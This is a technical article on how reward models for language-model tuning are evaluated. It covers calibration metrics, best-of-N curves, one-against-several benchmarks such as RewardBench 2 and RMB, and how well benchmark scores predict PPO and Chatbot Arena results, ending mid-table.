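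### Score gaps as probabilities

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two answers' scores into a probability that a rater would choose the first answer, so a single pair needs no bootstrap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on these gaps, and recommends checking calibration as well as accuracy on new pairs. A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often raters choose each answer. For example, across pairs where it gives one answer a probability of 70%, raters choose that answer 70% of the time.

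Researchers use three measures to test the probabilities.

- **Log loss** is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the answer that the rater chose. It is the training loss computed on new pairs. A constant 50% scores 0.69.
- **The Brier score** is the average of $(1-p)^2$ for the same $p$. A constant 50% scores 0.25.
- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that came true:

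$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed share}_b - \text{average stated probability}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. If half the predictions say 90% and come true 70% of the time, and the other half say 60% and come true 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.10.

In the first section's invented example, two reward models each ordered four of five pairs correctly. Model A has a Brier score of 0.12 and a log loss of 0.38. Model B scores 0.35 and 1.10, which is worse on both measures than predicting 50% for every pair. More than half of B's total penalty comes from its one confident error.

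Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does, because it has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty for one pair can't exceed 1. If a model raises the probability it assigns to the rejected answer from 99% to 99.9%, the Brier penalty rises from 0.98 to 1.00 and the log penalty from 4.6 to 6.9.

Both measures reward honest probabilities. If a share $q$ of raters would choose an answer and the reward model gives it probability $p$, the expected Brier penalty is

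$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. The second reflects disagreement among raters, which no reward model can remove. When raters split 60 to 40, even a perfect prediction scores 0.24, so Brier scores from datasets with different levels of disagreement aren't comparable.

The formula also means that one vote per pair is enough to push a model's probabilities toward the true shares if there are many pairs. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used this to train language-model judges. Reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each gave better results than supervised training on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. A reward based on the Brier score also worked better than one based on log loss, probably because log loss's large penalties made training unstable.

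ECE does not reward informative predictions. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, point out that a scorer can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same probability, equal to the average outcome. Such a scorer can't tell any two answers apart. They report ECE but compare reward probabilities using the Brier score and log loss.

### Changing the scale of the scores

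Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the predicted probabilities but not the accuracy. Suppose a reward model scores the two answers in every pair 1.1 apart and gets 75% of the pairs right. A gap of 1.1 corresponds to a predicted probability of 75%, so the model is calibrated.

| Scores multiplied by | Stated probability | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
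| 1/3 | 59% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 96% | 75% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

Temperature scaling undoes this kind of error. It divides every gap by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the logistic function:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{T}\right)$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss or ECE on labelled pairs kept out of training. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In the last row of the table, a $T$ of 3 would restore the original 75%. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 to the language model Gemma 3 12B on questions with two options, which lowers a probability of 95% to 71%.

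Platt scaling adds an offset $b$ and computes $\sigma(az+b)$, where $z$ is the raw score or gap. The offset is useful for predicting whether a single answer is correct. For a pair, it should be zero, since otherwise the probability would depend on which answer comes first. More flexible methods don't use a logistic curve. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used half of each dataset to correct the possible overconfidence of public reward models with histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin.

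The logistic of a single answer's score means very little without such a correction, because Bradley–Terry training leaves an additive constant undetermined for each prompt. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the logistic function directly to scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the average result was 0.90, although only 47% of the answers were correct.

A single temperature can't correct calibration errors that vary by prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the same score can correspond to a different probability that a response is good on a coding question than on a creative one. Scores also drift as the policy changes during reinforcement learning, so a correction fitted to an early checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

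More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) converted reward models' scores for the four answers to each RewardBench 2 question into probabilities and computed the ECE. Lower ECE correlated strongly, though not perfectly, with higher accuracy. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for math and precise instructions, where a small slip can make an answer wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the older RewardBench. Between its baseline and its best model, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9% and ECE fell from 26.7% to 5.2%. The link reflects how developers happen to train reward models, since multiplying a model's scores by a positive constant can change its ECE without changing its accuracy. Thies and colleagues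 leave the effect of calibration on tuning to future work.

Some papers use "calibration" for properties that don't guarantee that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model calibrated if an answer's score matches its rank among the policy's answers to the same prompt. *CHARM* (2025) uses the word for adjusting reward models to agree with Chatbot Arena scores.

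### What calibration can change in tuning

A correction that preserves the order of the scores can't affect best-of-N. Even in policy gradient, some calibration errors are harmless. If all scores are $c$ times too large, the training objective becomes

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

which is the original objective with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A developer who tunes $\beta$ can compensate for the error. Standard GRPO removes most of the effect anyway, because it rescales the advantages. An error that adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt disappears when training subtracts the average. The errors that can do damage are those that change the relative spacing of the answers to one prompt. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a tuning method based on the sizes of the scores, notes that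 poor calibration across candidate answers can amplify errors more than in a method that uses only their order.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes two reward models that estimate the probability that a coding agent's attempt to fix a software issue succeeded. The models were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but the first had about a third of the second's ECE. In reinforcement learning, the policy improved steadily with the first model and collapsed with the second.

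The two models also differed in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC is a form of pairwise accuracy that compares answers across prompts, and temperature scaling doesn't affect it. The better-calibrated model's AUROC was 0.095 higher. Its training data also came from a wider mix of agents and sources and had a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures, compared with 1:4 for the other model. Poor calibration, poor ranking or both may have caused the collapse.

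A second comparison has the same problem. Shum and colleagues tuned one policy with their final reward model, trained on about 100,000 examples, and another with a poorly calibrated reward model trained on 5,000. On Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, the first policy solved 31.3% of the tasks and the second solved 15.0%. The poorly calibrated reward model again had a lower AUROC.

Their best-of-N results are easier to interpret. When they changed the training data from two successes per failure to one success per four failures, ECE on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max rose from 0.121 to 0.299. The success rate from picking the best of 32 attempts rose slightly, from 71.0% to 71.8%.

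Shum and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a calibrated reward gives the same expected training update as the true one, but this doesn't hold in general. A scorer that gives every attempt the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its expected update is zero because all the scores are the same. Calibration is useful for training only when the scores also distinguish good answers from bad ones.

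### An experiment with a calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on the policy's answers during training. Their judge is a language model of about 26 billion parameters, built on Qwen3.8-27B. It receives a math problem, an answer, and the question of whether the final answer is correct. A trained output layer maps the model's last internal state to probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge generates no text and is not given the reference answer.

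To turn this output into a reward, the researchers first ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, which removes any bias toward the first option. They then apply Platt scaling with $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, which lowers a raw probability of 80% to 71%. They fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers written by four other language models and kept both fixed throughout training.

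The main comparison was with a second judge that used the same underlying language model, prompt and two correction steps. It differed only in taking its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions for the option letters. The other runs used the answer key as the reward, to give a ceiling, and random rewards, to give a floor.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each run lasted 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem, for a total of 25,600 answers. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the probabilities affects the update. Each run also logged whether each answer matched the key, but only the answer-key run used these results for training.

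| | Trained output layer | Next-word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on the policy's answers | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Policy's accuracy after tuning | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The last row shows results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with four attempts at each. The policy scored 72.2% before training, 76.9% after training with the answer key, and 72.8% after training with random rewards. Both judges therefore gave useful training signals, and the better one did as well as the answer key.

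Halving the calibration error, however, raised accuracy by only 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to +3.1). Agnihotri and Kapoor did one training run per reward, and two evaluations of the same checkpoint differed by almost a point, so they make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

They attribute the small difference to how GRPO learns. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was no correct answer to reinforce over an incorrect one, and neither judge could provide much useful signal. The better judge had an advantage only in the remaining groups. In those with a single correct answer, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, versus 52.3% for the other judge and 12.5% by chance.

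Both judges gave probabilities that were too low on average, by 0.04 to 0.06 for the better judge and 0.09 to 0.13 for the other. Part of the calibration gap could not have affected training, because subtracting the average probability of the eight answers removes any underestimate that applies equally to all of them.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because the better judge also ranked answers more accurately and both judges went through Platt scaling. A direct test would train one policy with a judge's raw probabilities and another with the same judge's corrected probabilities.

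In a further run, calibration worsened when the problems changed. The researchers trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed before tuning. The better judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Its AUROC was still 0.89, but its ECE rose to 0.11. The correction had been fitted to labels from problems of mixed difficulty, and it didn't carry over to a set where most answers were wrong. Trained on the judge's probabilities plus partial credit for correct steps, the policy still reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained on the answer key, a difference within the noise. The researchers propose refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. A refit of that size on code reduced ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

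*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) manipulated calibration more directly, training 16 copies of Qwen 2.5 7B to write faster programs under two training setups with eight calibration settings each. The reward corrected the programs' measured running times by multiplying them by one number and adding another, and these numbers varied across the settings. The trained policies performed almost equally well across the settings. The rewards came from measured times rather than a learned reward model, and rescaling or shifting all the times normally preserves their order. The result fits the algebra above, in which uniform errors of scale and offset do little harm, but the experiment didn't test errors that vary between answers.

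## Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest reward score, so one badly overrated answer is enough to produce a bad result. Several benchmarks therefore have the reward model choose among more than two answers. Some measure how often the chosen answer is right as the number of candidates grows, and others measure how often one good answer scores higher than several worse ones.

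### Thirty-two answers from one language model

PPE includes a correctness set as well as human votes. Frick and colleagues built this set from five benchmarks whose answers a program can check: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Four language models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini) each wrote 32 answers to each prompt, for up to 500 prompts per benchmark.

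The researchers dropped prompts on which all 32 answers were right or all were wrong, since the choice of answer would make no difference. With some exceptions, they also dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right answers, keeping those with 4 to 28 right answers out of 32. The lower limit is meant to exclude lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but it also excludes hard prompts with only one to three right answers, where a good reward model could help most. The final set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

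All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so a scorer gains nothing by recognizing which model wrote an answer. Preferring the longer answer doesn't work either. When Frick and colleagues paired right answers with wrong ones from the same set of 32, that rule chose the right one 46% of the time on average and only 31% on MBPP-Plus, though its accuracy on human votes was 59.8%. The best reward model on the right-wrong pairs, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69%.

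### The best-of-N curve

To compute a best-of-N curve, researchers draw N of the 32 answers at random, let the reward model pick the highest-scoring one, and check whether it is right. The average over many draws and prompts gives one point on the curve:

$$\text{curve}(N) = \mathbb{E}_{S_N}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{y \in S_N} r(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $S_N$ is the random draw, and $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At N = 1 there is only one answer to pick from, so the curve starts at the language model's ordinary accuracy. The upper limit at each N is the share of draws that contain at least one right answer.

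In this invented example, a language model writes eight answers to a prompt, three of them right. Reward model X ranks a wrong answer first, then the three right ones, then the other four wrong ones. Reward model Y ranks two right answers first, then three wrong ones, then the last right one, then the other two wrong ones. Both order 12 of the 15 right–wrong pairs correctly, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 80%.

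| N | Right answer available | Right answer picked by X | Right answer picked by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 54% | 54% |
| 3 | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| 4 | 93% | 49% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 38% | 89% |
| 6 | 100% | 25% | 96% |
| 7 | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The two curves are the same at N = 2, where picking the best answer is just a pairwise comparison, and they separate after that. X does well in small draws because they usually leave out the wrong answer that X ranks first. Larger draws include that answer more often, and a draw of all eight always does. The falling part of X's curve is a small example of overoptimization.

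Frick and colleagues found falling curves for many reward models on MBPP-Plus, which is consistent with their pairwise results. InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the right answer in only 44% of MBPP-Plus pairs, and a reward model with accuracy below 50% will tend to do worse with two candidates than with one.

They reduce each curve to three numbers.

- **The maximum score** is the highest point on the curve, which is 55% for X and 100% for Y.
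- **The end score** is the value at the largest N, which is 32 in PPE and 8 in the example. It is 0% for X and 100% for Y.
- **The squared error** compares the chosen answer with the best one in the draw:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{N=1}^{32} \mathbb{E}_{S_N}\Big[\big(g(\text{chosen answer}) - \max_{y \in S_N} g(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Because $g$ is always 0 or 1, the squared error is the share of draws in which a right answer was available and the reward model picked a wrong one. Averaged over the eight values of N, it is 0.51 for X and 0.07 for Y.

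The maximum score does not reflect any decline after the peak. A developer could reach that score by stopping at the best N, but would need labelled answers to find that N. The end score reflects the decline, but it is noisy because it uses only the top answer to each prompt. With 512 prompts and an end score of 60%, the 95% interval is about four percentage points either way. Frick and colleagues tuned policies with DPO and collected human votes on them. These three numbers predicted the votes less well than pairwise accuracy on the same set did.

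### ROC AUC after rescaling

ROC AUC, called AUROC in the previous section, measures the whole ranking. For a single prompt it equals pairwise accuracy over all right–wrong pairs, so it is 0.80 for both X and Y and can't show that X's top answer is wrong. That error matters a great deal for best-of-N but less for policy gradient, where every sampled answer affects the update.

Raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so Frick and colleagues first rescale them. For each prompt, the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

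$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \min_j r_j}{\max_j r_j - \min_j r_j}$$

This doesn't change the order of the answers to a prompt. It only matters when the calculation pools answers to different prompts.

With pooling, a reward model can order the answers to every prompt perfectly and still have an AUC below 1. Suppose an easy prompt has right answers with rescaled scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 and a wrong answer at 0, while a hard prompt has one right answer at 1 and wrong answers at 0.7, 0.4 and 0. No wrong answer outscores a right answer to the same prompt. But the hard prompt's wrong answer at 0.7 outscores two of the easy prompt's right answers, and the one at 0.4 outscores one, so the pooled AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. One extremely low score can also distort the result by pushing the rescaled scores of all the other answers to that prompt close to 1.

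### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Best-of-N changes which answers the user sees. The size of this change is the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's usual ones, the same quantity that policy gradient penalizes. It is at most

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The bound follows from looking at ranks. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

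$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Ties and repeated answers make the true value smaller than the bound. The bound is the same for good and bad reward models because its derivation uses only ranks.

At N = 32 the bound is about 2.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so selection makes a typical chosen answer about 12 times as likely as before. Frick and colleagues chose 32 partly because they expected a shift of similar size from PPO. But the bound grows slowly with N. Reaching 5 nats takes about 400 answers per prompt, and 10 takes about 60,000. Policy gradient training has no such limit, so a curve that is still rising at N = 32 doesn't rule out overoptimization in a long training run.

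### One good answer against several worse ones

Computing a curve requires many answers to each prompt, with a label for each one. A cheaper test pits one good answer against a few worse ones, and the reward model passes only if the good answer beats them all:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{k_i}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i}) > r(x_i,y_{l,ij})\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of test items, and item $i$ has $k_i$ rivals to the good answer. Guessing succeeds with probability $1/(k_i+1)$.

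*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares each winning answer with two to five rivals. Its prompts, mostly from WildChat, include 2,134 requests for help and 1,021 attempts to get harmful content. Fourteen language models wrote the answers, and GPT-4 graded them on a five-point scale. In a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's ordering 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness. This disagreement is a bigger problem for lists than for pairs, because the winner has to be correctly ranked above every rival.

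RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, uses three rivals. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus (staying on topic) and questions with several right answers. About 70% are unpublished prompts from real users. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the 160 instruction-following prompts carry as much weight as the 495 focus prompts. (The conference ICLR 2026 lists the same benchmark as *RewardEval*, which is therefore not separate evidence.)

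Scores on these tests are lower than pairwise accuracy largely because the best answer has to outscore several rivals instead of one. If a reward model is right in 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will score the best answer above all three rivals about 73% of the time (0.9³). A drop from 90% to 73% would therefore not be evidence of a new weakness.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because the same good answer appears in every comparison. If the reward model underrates that answer, it may rank it below all three rivals. Failures therefore cluster in fewer items, and the score falls less than it would if the errors were independent. In a simple model where each score is the answer's true quality plus normally distributed noise, a pairwise accuracy of 90% corresponds to 78% against three rivals.

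Data from a counselling benchmark fit this model well. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) test reward models on pairs of replies and on sets of one good reply and four worse ones. The two tests use different prompts, so the comparison is approximate.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Expected with independent errors | Expected with normal noise | Measured against four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
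| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5% | 56% | 67% | 67.0% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 70.5% | 25% | 42% | 39.5% |

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues argue that their one-against-several lists separate reward models better than pairs do, because the scores are more spread out. On helpfulness, the standard deviation across reward models and judges was 0.121 for lists and 0.076 for pairs. But RMB has about a fifth as many lists as pairs, so each list score is noisier. The two tests ranked the models almost identically on helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.93.

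The correlation for harmlessness was only 0.65, but part of the difference may come from a mistake in the data. Two Skywork critics have the same harmlessness score on lists as on pairs (0.614 for one and 0.578 for the other). Scoring the best answer above several others should be harder than scoring it above one, so the identical scores look like a copying error.

### Predicting best-of-N results

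Zhou, Zheng and colleagues checked RMB by having reward models pick the best of five answers, then scoring the chosen answers on MixEval, its harder version, Arena-Hard and AdvBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results across these benchmarks, and its one-against-several scores generally correlated more strongly than its pairwise ones. The original RewardBench, which uses pairs, correlated poorly.

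The check covered only reward models that output a score, and RMB's leaderboard lists eight of them. With eight models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.74 to differ from zero at the 5% level, so the small differences between the list and pair versions are weak evidence for either. Picking from five answers is also a mild test, since it moves the policy by at most 0.8 nats. Giving more weight to items that two large language models judged consistently did not improve the correlation.

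RewardBench 2 reports a much larger check, the best-of-16 comparison described in the first section. Across 113 reward models, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87. The best-of-16 results came from seven benchmarks in math, code, factual recall, reasoning and instruction following. The factuality domain of RewardBench 2 was the best single predictor, and its math domain predicted math and code results especially well.

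This correlation has two limits. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models themselves, varying the starting model, data and training settings, so many of the 113 are probably similar to each other. They also had to generate the answers with a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice between 16 made little difference. The correlation could be lower for a developer with a strong language model.

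The 2026 check of PRMB is smaller. PRMB's prompts come from 118 six-session courses of cognitive behavioral therapy, some real and some simulated. The counsellor's original reply is always the good answer. Language models wrote the worse answers and were told to include a subtle fault, such as judging the client. Three licensed practitioners each compared 200 pairs and preferred the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. A reward model might still pass some items just by recognizing which reply is the original.

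Reward models then picked the best of 16 replies from each of four language models. PRMB's ranking of the reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the results, and RewardBench 2's ranking had 0.63. These correlations appear to be based on only nine reward models, because nine would give both published p-values (0.036 and 0.067) and PRMB's leaderboard lists nine that output scores. With so few, the 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Two reward models swapping ranks could account for the whole difference between the two correlations.

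The outcome measure also favors PRMB. The researchers used BERTScore to measure how similar each chosen reply was to the counsellor's reply, and PRMB also rewards a preference for the counsellor's reply. The result therefore does not show that the chosen replies were better counselling. Zhou, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

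### Predicting PPO results

Malik and colleagues again used Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy when they tested 17 reward models with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. In the table, "matching prompts" means that the reward model's training data included the collection the PPO prompts came from.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
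| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results. But with PPO they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while a Tulu-based reward model with a benchmark score of only 49.8 improved it by 6.1. The Llama-based models still did badly when the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

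Across all 17 reward models, the Pearson correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is about 0.72, but it falls to about 0.2 without the worst reward model, which scored 6.1 and led to a policy that scored 38.0. The Spearman correlation across all 17 is close to zero. The Llama-based models also scored high on RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and both parts of PPE, so the mismatch with PPO isn't specific to the one-against-several format.

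Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its lineage with the policy. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, rather than use the finished reward model. They base this on three reward models and one policy. The two lineages they compared, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The team did not test more distant pairings because PPO is hard to run when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers.

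The cause is also unclear. In a separate test with 977 prompts and eight language models, reward models slightly favored answers from their own base model or its family. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy toward Llama-like answers instead of better ones, but the PPO experiment does not test this.

### High NDCG, low Spearman

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from real users. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the user's known wishes and the other to miss them, and human raters judged both to be high in general quality. The benchmark uses pairwise accuracy, but Ma, Gao and colleagues checked it against both best-of-16 and PPO, using six reward models and a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger language model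 judged how well the resulting answers met each user's wishes.

| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, a correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), the other measure that Ma and colleagues emphasize, is much higher, at 0.92 for best-of-N and 0.93 for PPO.

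NDCG comes from research on search engines, where the top results matter most. The calculation goes down the benchmark's ranking and adds up a gain for each reward model, with smaller weights further down:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{2^{\text{rel}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $\text{rel}_i$ is 6 if the reward model in position $i$ had the best downstream result, 5 if it had the second best, and so on down to 1. NDCG divides this sum by the sum for a perfect ranking.

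The gains are 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so the best reward model counts for more than the other five together. A benchmark that puts it first gets an NDCG of at least about 0.90, even if it ranks the other five in reverse order. The high figures therefore reflect little more than InternLM2-7B coming first on every list. The benchmark's last-placed reward model came second in both downstream tests, but this error barely lowers NDCG. It lowers Spearman correlation sharply, because Spearman gives all positions equal weight.

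NDCG also has a high baseline. For six reward models, a random order averages 0.70 and a reversed one gets 0.50. Two older personalized test sets that Ma and colleagues used for comparison scored between 0.66 and 0.70, about the same as a random order. The new benchmark scored higher because it ranked the best reward model first, which a random order of six would do one time in six.

Ma and colleagues defend the rankings with confidence intervals of about three percentage points around each reward model's accuracy. These intervals show that the benchmark measured the six reward models precisely, but not that the correlation would hold for another six. The claim that the benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of tuning therefore goes beyond the evidence.

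The PPO results are also erratic. The researchers set the penalty for drifting from the starting policy to zero, and two of the six tuned policies scored lower on average than the untuned one. Skywork-V2-8B chose correctly in 72% of the pairs about society and culture, but tuning with it lowered the policy's score on those questions from 0.14 to 0.02. On lifestyle questions, tuning with the same reward model raised the score from 0.15 to 0.36. The PPO ranking may therefore partly reflect which training runs happened to collapse.

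## The direct test: nine reward models, one language model and human votes

In September 2024, Frick and colleagues tuned nine copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and had users of Chatbot Arena vote on the results. They checked which of PPE's metrics predicted the votes. No other published experiment appears to test accuracy, separability, confidence agreement and rank correlation against human votes on tuned language models.

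### How the experiment worked

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The nine reward models were popular, general-purpose models with high scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time. Frick and colleagues chose strong models because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart, and stopped at nine because of the cost.

They collected 8,000 prompts. Of these, 7,000 came from the same pool of Chatbot Arena conversations as PPE's human-preference test, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from the MATH training set. The rest of the experiment had five steps.

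1. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, or 128,000 in all. The researchers varied the sampling temperature at random to make the answers more diverse.
2. Each reward model scored all the answers. Its top answer to a prompt became "chosen", and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became "rejected". All nine reward models shared the same draw. If the draw for a prompt was 9, each reward model rejected the answer that it had ranked ninth.
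3. DPO tuned one copy of the policy on each reward model's 8,000 pairs, with identical settings.
4. The nine tuned policies entered Chatbot Arena together with three untuned models. From September 10 to 16, users compared answers from two of these twelve models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,030 per model. (The paper's text puts the number of models at 13, but its results list 12, which also fits the average number of votes.)
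5. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes gave each of the twelve an Arena score.

Only the second step differed between reward models, so differences between the policies come from the reward models or from chance. The bootstrap intervals account for chance in the votes but not in training, because each reward model was used to tune only one policy. We don't know how much two policies tuned with the same reward model would differ.

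### What the voters preferred

The last column adjusts the scores for answer length and formatting.

| Reward model used for tuning | Arena score | 95% interval | Style-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct)* | 1228 | 1218–1238 | 1229 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 |
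| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 |
| *None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting policy)* | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 |
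| *None (Llama-3-8B-Instruct)* | 1152 | 1143–1162 | 1152 |

The choice of reward model mattered a good deal. Tuning with Athene-RM-70B raised the policy's score by 38 points, closing most of the 50-point gap between the starting policy and a model of the same generation with nearly nine times as many parameters. A 38-point lead means winning about 55% of the votes in direct comparisons.

Four of the nine tuned policies scored two to six points below the starting policy. Their intervals overlap almost completely with the starting policy's, so tuning may not have made them worse, but it produced no visible gain. A reward model that scored answers at random would have roughly the same effect, because its pairs would push the policy in no consistent direction.

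Eight of the nine policies fall into two groups of four, with the ArmoRM policy in between. The intervals of the top four all lie above those of the bottom four, but the order within each group is mostly noise. To predict these results, a metric mainly has to rank the top group's reward models (the two Athene models, InternLM2-7B and OffsetBias) above the bottom group's (the two Skywork models, InternLM2-20B and Nemotron).

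More votes would not have helped much. The nine scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the standard error of a single score is about 5, so noise in the votes lowers the correlations by only a few percent. The small number of reward models is a much bigger limitation.

### How well each metric predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on the human-preference test best predicted the votes. Separability, confidence agreement and row-wise Pearson correlation predicted them less well, and the Spearman and Kendall correlations with the human ranking had almost no relation to the votes.

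The table below is a new calculation from the paper's published scores, not a copy of its reported figures. It shows the correlation between each metric, computed on all 16,038 battles, and the nine policies' unadjusted Arena scores. The intervals use the standard approximation for Pearson correlations.

| Metric | Correlation | 95% interval | Without the two Athene models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 | 0.28 |
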